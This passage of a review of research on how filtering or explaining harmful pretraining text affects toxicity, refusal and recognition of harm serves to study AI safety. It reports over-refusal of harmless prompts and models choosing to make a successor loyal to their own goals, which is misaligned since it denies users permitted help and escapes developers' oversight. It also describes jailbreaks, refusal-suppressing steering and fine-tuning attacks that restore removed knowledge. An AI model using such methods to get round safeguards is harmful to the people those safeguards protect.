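It is less clear why the quality filter also raised toxic generation. Part of the reason may be that, in both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores had higher text quality than those with low scores, so a quality filter may keep a lot of well-written abuse. But removing the best-written documents raised toxic generation by about the same amount, and Longpre and colleagues admit that their single measure of quality can't explain this.

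The small differences in the table deserve little weight. The researchers trained one model per setting, and they report two scores for unfiltered C4 on one toxicity test, 91.2 in the toxicity comparison and 93.1 in the quality comparison. The trend is more convincing, because identification falls steadily on both corpora as the filter gets stricter.

The filter may also have removed text that wasn't harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering strategies they describe. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also left groups that face discrimination less well represented in the data. A model that has read little about a group might be worse at noticing abuse aimed at that group, however much abuse it has read in general. Longpre and colleagues' experiment can't separate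 the effect of losing text about these groups from the effect of losing harmful text. If the missing text about these groups explains the result, a more precise filter would solve much of the problem.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that, during pretraining, developers should prioritise a model's ability to identify toxic text and leave reducing its toxic output until later. This is good advice only if later training can reduce toxic output in a model trained on a lot of abusive text.

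### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding toxic text rather than removing it. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very loose rules, to about 20 billion tokens of C4. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of C4 constant, so that no model lost any clean text. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, twice on each mixture.

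Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost completely clean, whereas Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter removed 39% of it. The versions differ slightly because Longpre and colleagues did not apply the list of banned words that C4's creators had used. The two experiments therefore cover different ranges of exposure, and in both, models that saw more toxic text were better at identifying it.

The models answered yes or no to whether a text was toxic, after seeing four worked examples in the prompt. They got steadily better at this as the share of 4chan in their training data grew. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. With equal amounts of training text, they scored 31.2% without 4chan, 32.8% at a 20% share and 31.4% at 25%. These scores are all low, since guessing would score 25%.

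### How a rare concept gets tangled up with others

Li and colleagues also propose a mechanism. A model's activations at any point in a text can be described as a position in a space with many dimensions. Earlier research suggests that models often represent a concept as a direction in this space, so a toxic text lies further along the "toxicity" direction than a polite one.

A model needs to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so it can't give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Some have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other concept:

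E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Each v is an arrow of length 1 that points in a concept's direction. A concept's entanglement is 0 if its arrow is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it shares a line with one of them. For example, three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart on a flat sheet of paper each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to within 30 degrees of each other, their entanglement rises to 0.87 but the third's can drop to 0.26, so a model can keep one concept distinct by crowding others together.

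Li and colleagues suspected that rare concepts become more entangled with others. They tested this on a tiny model with four dimensions, which had to learn 12 patterns from three sources. For N concepts in M dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is about 0.43 here, but the typical value in practice was about 0.8. When the researchers reduced the data from one source, its patterns became more entangled than the rest. As they added the data back, the entanglement fell towards the level of the others.

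If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on little abuse might represent it in a direction close to that of a more common concept, such as anger or talk about ethnic groups. Using that direction to detect abuse would also flag angry but harmless text, and suppressing it would damage the model's ability to discuss those subjects. More abuse in the training data would give toxicity a more distinct direction, making it easier to detect and suppress.

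To look for this in the real models, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on 8,960 texts that people had rated for toxicity, with one probe for each attention head, a component that carries information between different parts of a text. On average, probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan data were about one percentage point more accurate than those on the model trained without it. The gain was small, but the 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate, and those heads are the useful ones for controlling a model. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction in each model, about 11 were toxic in the 4chan model and about 6 in the other.

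The probes show that the model trained with 4chan data distinguishes toxic text slightly better. They are weaker evidence that less entanglement explains the improvement, because Li and colleagues measured entanglement directly only in the tiny model. A probe could also become more accurate because the model represents toxicity more strongly, even if the toxicity direction overlaps with others as much as before.

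### Making the model less toxic afterwards

For a developer, it matters more whether the 4chan models are easier to clean up. Li and colleagues tried several methods, the simplest of which was a prompt asking for respectful language. They also tried steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the activations of 30 selected attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The other methods were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

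The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained with 10% 4chan data. Toxicity scores come from Perspective and run from 0 to 100. Prediction error measures damage to the model's general language ability. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Toxigen prompts: C4 only | Toxigen prompts: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: C4 only | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan | Prediction error: C4 only | Prediction error: 10% 4chan |
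|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

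Without intervention, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the C4 model, but it is less toxic after any of these interventions. The difference is small for supervised fine-tuning and large for DPO, which is encouraging because many developers already use DPO or something like it.

The steering results look better than they are because, at the same strength, steering damages the 4chan model's language more than the C4 model's. It is fairer to compare versions with similar prediction error, such as the C4 model with strong steering (2.88) and the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85). In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on the Toxigen prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the other set (14.3 against 13.3). The prompting and DPO results don't have this problem.

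With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then increased again, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. DPO worked about equally well at 10% and 15% and less well at 20%. Li and colleagues don't know exactly why, and they advise developers to experiment to find the right share for their own models. They also claim to have given a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data, which is too strong for a study of one small model.

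They also tested GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a prompt so that the model complies with a harmful request. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. Strong steering reduced this to 46% for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That gap is only 15 of the 200 prompts tested and could easily be chance.

### Experiments from 2026

Three later experiments are relevant to the argument, but none added raw abuse to a corpus as Li and colleagues did, so they are at best partial replications.

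In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. The others also received material made from harmful web pages, including rewritten passages and examples of refusal, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. When the models were given the beginning of a harmful text to complete, the safe-only model was the least safe under ordinary sampling. Probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models that received the extra material earlier. Both results fit Wu's argument, but the safe-only model's training also lacked examples of refusal, and this may explain its unsafe completions just as well as a lack of knowledge about harm.

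Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied the effect of the last text a model is trained on before post-training. They trained copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model on 500 million tokens each, with a different kind of text for each copy. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After the same instruction training, which included some refusals, these two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. They then trained both copies with DPO on general preference data, which weakens refusal as a side effect. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 in the copy trained on harmful scenarios.

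A copy trained on prose about how AI models should behave gained little or no protection, so the harmful scenarios, the critiques or both seem to have been necessary. The protection also depended on the scenarios and critiques coming last in training. But Lu and colleagues measured refusal, and a model can retain its refusals better without becoming better at recognising harm.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, measured recognition directly. They took web text that its publishers had already filtered for quality and safety, and after each short passage they inserted a small classifier's verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". A model trained on such verdicts in both pretraining and post-training caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for one trained on them only in post-training. The first model's precision was slightly lower, at 94.9% compared with 97.8%.

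This supports the claim that post-training can't fully replace what a model learns about harm in pretraining. But the researchers improved recognition by labelling text that was mostly harmless, without adding any abuse to it. This suggests a model can learn a good deal about harm from fairly clean, clearly labelled text.

The same team used an invented world of drugs and their effects to test Wu's prediction that models would generalise past a filter. They treated a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable, because a patient might ask about side effects, but treated naming drug B as a way to cause heart failure as harmful. They removed all the harmful statements and trained a small model on the rest. An attacker who wrote the first words of the model's reply still got harmful answers 30.6% of the time, because the model had learned to reverse the facts. When the team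 removed every mention of dangerous effects, harmful answers almost stopped, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Wu's prediction held in this test, though most real harms would require the model to infer much more than a reversed sentence.

### From abuse to weapons and malware

All these models are tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues' largest mixture was under 26 billion tokens, whereas current models train on trillions. It is hard to predict how the effect changes with size, because a larger model has more dimensions in which to separate its concepts but also more concepts to store. In *Beyond Safe Data*, models given safety verdicts only in post-training improved quickly as their size increased from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, although a gap remained. If that trend continues, exposure in pretraining may matter much less for the largest models.

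This argument is harder to justify for weapons than for abuse. Recognising an insult and writing one take much the same knowledge, so it makes sense that a filter weakens both. But a model can learn enough from news reports and arms treaties to recognise a question about nerve agents. Rathi and Radford's experiments with medicine also suggest that filtering out a technical subject need not stop a model from recognising it.

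*Deep Ignorance* treats toxic text and hazardous technical material separately. It notes that Li et al. and Maini et al. both found that filtering out toxic or generally harmful text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack through the prompt. Maini et al. speculated that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. That could be true of abuse without being a reason to keep papers on enhancing viruses in the training data.

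None of these experiments varied how much misinformation a model read. Spotting a false claim depends mostly on knowing the truth, and a good filter would leave accurate text in the training data. Exposure to misinformation might still help a model recognise hoaxes that recur in the same form, so BlueDot's suggestion is reasonable, but these experiments didn't test it.

Among technical subjects, Wu's argument may be strongest for malware. A model can recognise a request for ransomware from its stated purpose. Finding a few malicious lines in an ordinary-looking software package is more like the DynaHate test, because the lines are deliberately hidden and their vocabulary offers few clues. If filtering affects code as it affected C4, a filtered model might do well on obvious malware and badly on disguised malware. A test that used only obvious samples would then miss most of the loss in detection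 ability.

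## The case for keeping harmful text and explaining it

Instead of deleting a racist essay from the corpus or training on it unchanged, a developer can have another model rewrite it as a lesson that reports its claims and explains what is wrong with them, or keep the original and attach a warning. The model being trained then learns what racist essays say, as Wu wanted, along with the objections to them.

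Researchers wanted to build this understanding into the model before this method existed. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) lists drawbacks of leaving safety to a separate classifier, such as the extra computing power it needs, and argues that in the long term a chatbot should understand for itself that what it is saying is unsafe. Maini and colleagues presented a full pretraining recipe for this aim at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

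### From a web page to a lesson

Maini and colleagues score each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), using classifiers they chose to miss as little unsafe text as possible. The scale is strict enough that mild swearing or a passing reference to alcohol gets a 1. A brief mention of politics or religion can get a 2, stereotypes or moderate violence get a 3, and hate speech and instructions for harmful acts get a 5.

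Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rewrites pages that score 1 to 3. The software picks a format at random, such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a parent talking to a child, usually for an audience of middle-school students. The prompts require the model to keep all the core ideas, explain why anything sensitive is sensitive, and make each sentence harmless even when quoted alone.

Suppose a page of advice for door-to-door sellers contains this invented passage:

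> If the old lady wants to think it over, tell her the price goes up at midnight. It doesn't, but pensioners can't stand to miss a bargain.

A rewritten version might read:

> Some dishonest sellers invent a deadline, such as a price rise at midnight, so that a customer has no time to think or ask a relative. This lie can cost people money they need. Sellers who try it on older people often rely on an unfair stereotype about them. A customer who feels rushed can wait until the next day.

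The rewrite describes the trick, its purpose and its usual victim, but leaves out the instruction to use it. A model trained only on the rewrite could still learn to recognise a false deadline, without being trained to write in the seller's voice.

A model instead turns pages that score 4 or 5 into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses, explains the problem and may suggest an alternative. In the sales example, the user might ask for a script to frighten pensioners into handing over their savings. The team also had a model turn such conversations into short articles about the ethics involved, which they call moral education data.

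The last part of the recipe is labelling, in which the team insert a special warning token at random points in unsafe text. The rate is 5% of the text's length, so a 200-token passage gets about ten. The model learns to predict this token like any other, and so learns to associate it with harmful text.

When the trained model generates text, a method called SafeBeam uses the probability the model assigns to the warning token coming next. It keeps several candidate continuations, drops the half where that probability is highest, and continues from the most probable remaining candidate.

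### Removal alone against the full recipe

The recipe's best-known result is a fall in attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, from 38.8% to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues gave all their models safety training, after which the models refused nearly everything. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but still weaken refusals, before measuring both of these rates. The table shows how the rate changed as the team altered the pretraining text.

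| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0 and rephrased pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| Full recipe, with warning tokens and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Removal alone did worse than no filtering at all. Maini and colleagues' explanation is essentially Wu's, that the model had never seen unsafe patterns.

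But the filter in this comparison was very broad. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran Maini and colleagues' classifier on another large corpus, and only 77.4% of the documents scored 0. Keeping only those would discard more than a fifth of the documents, including pages that merely mention politics or alcohol. The result is therefore weak evidence against a narrow filter, such as one that removes papers about dangerous viruses. Part of the five-point gap between the two small models may also be due to chance.

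The table also lacks the most useful comparison, a model trained on pages scored 0 plus refusals and moral education, but no rephrased pages, so it is unclear how much rephrasing helps once a model has seen plenty of refusals. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but it lowered the rate by only 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rephrasing and 8.5 for refusals. The final fall to 8.4% depends on labelling during pretraining. When the team introduced the warning tokens only in later instruction training, the rate was about 30%.

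Minder and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because their filter removed only documents scoring 3 or more, about 5.5% of the training tokens. They also tried keeping those documents and inserting a short comment into each, and into an equal amount of harmless text. In each comment, an assistant reflects on the text in light of a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made the corpus only 0.55% longer. After identical post-training, 3-billion-parameter models trained on this corpus resisted jailbreaks better than both the unfiltered baseline and the filtered model.

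Removal alone sometimes helps. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied text about AI systems rather than abuse. They gave 6.9-billion-parameter models dilemmas such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. A model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained without most text about AI. A third model, trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, chose it 9% of the time. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of its training text. Combining them with the filter worked about as well as using them alone.

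Deletion helped in this experiment, but good examples helped much more. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, but their advantage also held on questions with no matching documents, where the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%.

The main argument for rewriting harmful text is that it preserves knowledge, but the evidence is mixed. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe text risks losing facts, yet their safe-only model averaged 42.7% on nine general tests, against 42.8% for the model trained on raw text. The safe-only model scored 34.6% on trivia questions, and adding rephrased pages lowered this to 33.0%. Sam and colleagues found the opposite in a later experiment with the same kinds of rewritten data. Their model trained on rewritten pages from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for their safe-only model.

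Maini and colleagues also claim that their interventions help a model understand why a request is unsafe. But their attack tests, like those of Lu and colleagues, measure whether a model refuses unsafe requests, not whether it recognizes them as unsafe.

### When to introduce the explanations

Maini and colleagues used their changed corpus from the start of pretraining. Sam and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, asked whether a model should learn from safe text first, so they gave some models the rewritten pages and refusals only after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Some versions also included the warning tokens. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate.

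| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Ordinary sampling here means picking the next token at random from the ten most likely, with more likely tokens picked more often. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs some general knowledge before it can make much sense of the explanations, and that it may learn shallow rules if they come too early. They also suggest that SafeBeam may benefit from as much practice as possible, because it depends on a reliable link between the warning token and harmful text. Both ideas are hypotheses, and neither explains why SafeBeam resisted the automated jailbreaks best after a delay.

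Starting earlier also means more safety material in total, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. In response, the paper notes that more material did not consistently make the models safer. This is reasonable, since the 0% start would have been the best throughout if only quantity mattered, but a cleaner test would give every model the same amount of safety material.

The results are weak evidence on whether a model should read raw abuse early, because most of the material was safe or rewritten. The labelled text was closest to raw abuse, and introducing it early worked better in most of the tests with SafeBeam. Minder and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a smaller experiment with models of 1.7 billion parameters. When they kept the harmful documents but trained the model to predict only the comments, it followed the written values hardly better than an unfiltered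 one. Learning to predict the harmful text seems to have helped when an explanation came with it, though this was only one variation in that experiment.

Minder and colleagues also compared adding comments throughout pretraining with adding them only in its final stage. In moral dilemmas about AI, their larger model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often when it had seen the comments from the start. The advantage was only about 4 points in their smaller model, so small experiments may understate the value of starting early. Adding the comments late worked as well or slightly better for resisting jailbreaks.

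Tice and colleagues, who also studied how an AI chooses to act, got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last 10% of training. So a developer who mainly wants a model to refuse harmful requests can probably wait, and may not have to retrain an existing model from scratch. The case for starting early is stronger for the values a model applies when nobody has asked for anything harmful, but even there the two studies disagree.

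### Dangerous facts survive a rewrite

The rewritten sales pitch still teaches the false-deadline trick, which does no harm because people need to know about the trick to avoid it. But a rewritten page on making a nerve agent is still a recipe if it keeps the steps and adds a warning. In one of their prompts, Maini and colleagues ask the rewriting model to retain as much knowledge as possible while using its discretion to filter out harmful content. The model can do both for a page about the Holocaust, one of the team's own examples, but the two requests conflict when the page is a weapons manual.

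*Beyond Safe Data* also tested rewriting the harmful statements in its invented world of drugs and effects so that they called each outcome dangerous. This worked less well than deleting them. When an attacker wrote the first words of the reply, the model gave harmful answers 43.0% of the time with rewriting and 30.6% with deletion. After harmless fine-tuning, the rates were 62.0% and 43.2%. The rewriting used a simple template and the model had only 135 million parameters, so more careful rewriting might do better, although a warning against giving somebody drug B because it causes heart failure still tells the reader what drug B can do.

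Maini and colleagues' recipe partly addresses the risk of keeping dangerous information, because it turns the most harmful pages into refusals rather than rephrasing them. This works only if the classifier gives dangerous pages a high score. Its scale mostly measures offensive language, adult themes and incitement, so a sober paper on how a virus spreads could easily score 0. Sam and colleagues concede that their approach, which uses a broad notion of toxicity and harm, would probably need additional work for bioweapons and cybersecurity. A developer could delete narrow technical material and keep text about abuse and manipulation, with explanations added.

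The method also depends on the model that rewrites the text. Maini and colleagues' early prompts produced summaries so sanitised that they often skipped critical details, and a later version was wordy and still left things out. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked best. If the rewriting model misses a coded insult, it may repeat it in the teacher's calm voice, which is worse than leaving it in its original context. A model trained on fraud only through such lessons may also struggle with real scams, which are written in a different style.

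Scoring errors can also carry over into the rewritten data. Minder and colleagues had a stronger model check the documents that Maini and colleagues' classifier had scored 5, and it agreed with the score for only about 3% of them. In a corpus like that, many of the refusals would start from fairly harmless pages, which might teach a model to refuse too much. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals when they tested harmless questions about sensitive subjects, but Minder and colleagues found that the released model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. The rewritten corpus was probably not the main cause, because the rate fell to 17.3% when they gave the underlying model different instruction training. Attacks also succeeded more often after that change.

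Li and colleagues point out that a warning token at a random position can come before the harmful words it is supposed to mark. Their alternative is to use the regular "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts described earlier, each of which applies to the passage just before it. In the invented world, this cut the two rates of harmful answers to 7.6% and 2.2%.

None of these methods gives an open-weight model much protection from someone determined to misuse it. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Maini and colleagues' model on harmful requests and answers, more than 75% of attacks succeeded, or more than 60% with SafeBeam. With Li and colleagues' own method, 7% of attacks succeeded when the developer controlled fine-tuning and use, but 79.5% succeeded without that control.

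Explaining harmful text may also make a model easier to attack. When Minder and colleagues altered their models' internal activations to suppress refusal, the models trained on the comments lost the most resistance to jailbreaks. The team suggest that these models may represent harm more distinctly, which would make the representation easier to find and switch off. The experiment with 4chan posts relied on the same property to make a model less toxic.

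## Whether a filtered model can still recognise what was removed

In the toxicity experiments, models trained on less abuse were somewhat worse at identifying it. If the same is true of technical subjects, a model trained on nothing about enhancing viruses may fail to recognise when a user asks about it. Rathi and Radford tested this most directly, using medicine. They chose it because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities, but small models can learn a measurable amount of medicine.

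### Three ways to remove medicine

Rathi and Radford trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because even their largest models were poor at medicine when trained on ordinary web text. They counted symptoms, treatments, virology and neurology as medical, but not psychology, pregnancy or public health.

Medical words are scattered through this corpus, which makes it hard to filter them out by removing whole documents. Only about 23% of the documents contain no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens are medical. The document filter flagged 18% of the documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical. It therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and still left medical fragments in the documents it kept. Models can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, did when it picked up basic French from short French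 phrases in English pages.

Token-level filtering comes in two versions, loss masking and removal. Suppose a page contains the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and phoned his daughter." With loss masking, the training algorithm doesn't adjust the model's weights to predict "inserted the catheter", but those words stay in the input and the model can use them to predict the rest of the sentence. Removal replaces the medical words with a placeholder, so the model never receives them. This is more thorough but leaves gaps in the text.

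Rathi and Radford compared token-level and document-level filtering by training models of 521 million parameters on corpora with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. When a token-filtered model and a document-filtered model were equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered model was better at predicting biology text, which they wanted to preserve.

### What the models failed to learn

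The main experiment used models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford measured how well each filtered model predicted medical articles, then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match it. The largest model trained with token removal predicted the articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of its compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

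Compute in these experiments grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so these factors can be converted into model sizes. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of roughly 20 million parameters, and the one trained with document filtering did about as well as an unfiltered model of roughly 330 million. Twenty million is below the smallest size in the main experiment, so the factor of 7,000 is only a rough estimate.

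When Rathi and Radford began loss masking 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective.

Prediction error can overstate how much medical knowledge filtering has removed, because a model that has not been trained to produce medical words will give them a low probability even if it has learned some medicine. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical questions, one from India and one from the United States. Their scores in the other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall, although token filtering slightly lowered the biology score.

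The models also gave free-form answers to health questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat. Rathi and Radford say in one place in the paper that token filtering made correct answers about ten times rarer, and in another that it made them up to twenty times rarer. The filtered models did nearly as well as the baseline on ordinary instructions.

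Each model interpreted the question using the nearest familiar meaning and answered it, without indicating that it lacked the relevant knowledge. Lack of knowledge about a subject evidently doesn't lead a model to refuse questions about it, so a developer who wants refusals has to train for them.

### Training the medicine back in

Rathi and Radford also attacked the models by fine-tuning them on medical articles until each one matched the unfiltered baseline. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that, like circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its activations on the forbidden subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attack needed 1.5 times as many tokens to undo document filtering as to undo RMU, 3 times as many for loss masking and 13 times as many for token removal. Most of RMU's effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, although it had looked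 far stronger than filtering before the attack.

Filtering still took little training to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated much of the medical experiment and added their own method, called suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, so that the model gets worse at predicting them. The table shows their results for models of about a billion parameters. The first three columns give the change in prediction error relative to an unfiltered model, and the last gives the amount of medical text a model must train on to match the unfiltered model on medical articles.

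| Method | Ordinary web text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens needed to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token removal | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

With suppression, the attack needed about 20 times as many tokens. The total, 2.09 million, is still only 0.010% of the number used in pretraining, and anyone with a modest collection of medical papers could supply it.

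The two filters in the table each removed a fifth of the corpus. Token removal raised the error on medical questions 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, and the error on biology questions 2.3 times as much. So it removed more medical knowledge here but wasn't clearly more selective. Rathi and Radford compared filters that left models equally ignorant of medicine, so this result doesn't refute theirs, but the damage to neighbouring subjects may be larger than their exam scores suggest.

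Larger models seem to lose more from filtering and yet need proportionally less fine-tuning to recover. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, offer an explanation for both trends. They withheld the training signal for single skills, such as getting out of check in chess, and compared models that had made equal progress on everything else. For the chess skill, withholding examples changes the logarithm of the model's odds of making a legal move by

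ln((f + τ) / (1 + τ))

Here f is the share of the skill's examples that the developer keeps, and τ is how much a model learns about the skill from the rest of the corpus, relative to what the skill's own examples add. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.014 later. The odds for a model trained on none of the skill's examples (f = 0) therefore fell from about 13% to about 1.4% of the odds for a model trained on all of them.

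The gap widens because the skill's own examples account for a growing share of what the fully trained model can do. But the filtered model also improves at everything else, so it needs fewer examples of the skill to catch up. The formula predicted the chess results closely, but Marosi and Antal had to fit extra parameters for most of the other skills.

They also tested the programming language Rust in a 7-billion-parameter model. With 97% of the Rust documents removed, the model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. It closed half of that gap using 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy.

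### Telling medical text from other text

In their simplest recognition test, Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on each model's activations to sort medical tokens from non-medical ones. Overall, the token-filtered models did only marginally worse than the unfiltered baseline, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

A model can contain enough information to identify a subject it was never taught. This may be because a model trained with token removal has hardly ever processed a word like "catheter", which alone could make its activations on that word unusual. A probe could learn to detect those unusual activations even if the model represents nothing about medicine.

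The probe was also trained on about two million tokens, labelled to show which words were medical. The result shows that the information is available for a developer to use, but not that the model uses it when answering a question. The replies about botulism and Covid suggest that by default it doesn't.

### Teaching the model to refuse

In a next test, closer to what a developer would do, Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions in a single sentence and to answer ordinary instructions normally. They then tried new prompts of both kinds and had another language model count the refusals. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

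The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. This suggests that a model doesn't need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. The refusal training included medical questions but no medical answers, so a developer could train a model to refuse questions about a dangerous subject without putting the dangerous knowledge back.

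Only removal improved refusals. With loss masking, the model refused medical questions slightly less often than the baseline did, so Rathi and Radford's claim in their introduction that token filtering in general improves refusals is too broad. The difference between the two methods does fit their explanation, because a model trained with loss masking has received medical words as input many times and only lacks training in producing them.

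The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Yet the probes showed that document-filtered models can distinguish medical text, so the model had the information but didn't learn to use it during refusal training. In a second version of the test, the models only had to produce a single special token instead of a written refusal. Most of the over-refusal disappeared, and the document-filtered model was only slightly behind the baseline. Its problem may have had more to do with learning to write refusals than with recognising medicine.

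Doubling the refusal rate also doesn't show that the model refuses reliably. The baseline had the same short training and might catch up with more examples. A developer trying to stop a model from helping with weapons would want it to refuse nearly every time, and the experiment wasn't designed to measure how much training that takes.

### Neurology and infectious disease

The filtered models had much more trouble making distinctions within the removed subject. Rathi and Radford trained probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Token-filtered models were about as good as the baseline at telling either kind from non-medical text, but substantially worse at telling the two apart.

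Token-filtered models were also worse than document-filtered models at telling medical topics apart. A document filter leaves medical fragments in the corpus, and these may teach a model roughly which words relate to the brain and which to infections. If so, the thoroughness that made token removal best in the refusal test also makes it harder for a model to distinguish topics within medicine.

Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control within a removed domain. They may be right, but they ran this test only on their smallest models, which have 61 million parameters. In the easier test, small token-filtered models also lagged, but larger ones nearly caught up. The same could happen here, though a larger model would have to work out the difference between two fields from text that mentions neither.

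### Unfamiliar words and malicious uses

These results seem to conflict with the toxicity experiments, but Rathi and Radford argue that the tasks are different. A model asked to refuse medical questions only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Abusive text is made mostly of words that also appear in harmless text, so to recognise abuse the model has to judge how somebody is using familiar words, which is much harder.

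This explanation accounts for most of their own results. It predicts that removal should work better than loss masking in the refusal test, and that models should have trouble telling two unfamiliar subjects apart. It is also consistent with filtering having a small effect on detecting obvious abuse and a larger effect on detecting examples written to fool classifiers.

Evidence from unfiltered models also suggests that recognising a request they can't answer and recognising a harmful one are different skills. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of similar requests, one that a model can't answer and one that it shouldn't, such as requests for the phone number of an invented person and of a real person whose privacy is at stake. Each request also has a harmless counterpart.

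A probe trained to detect the unanswerable requests was 58% to 63% accurate on the harmful ones, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on the harmful requests was 80% to 86% accurate on the unanswerable ones. The two kinds of refusal share many of the same internal mechanisms, which may be why a filtered model can learn to refuse what it doesn't know. But a signal that the model doesn't know something doesn't reliably indicate whether a request is harmful.

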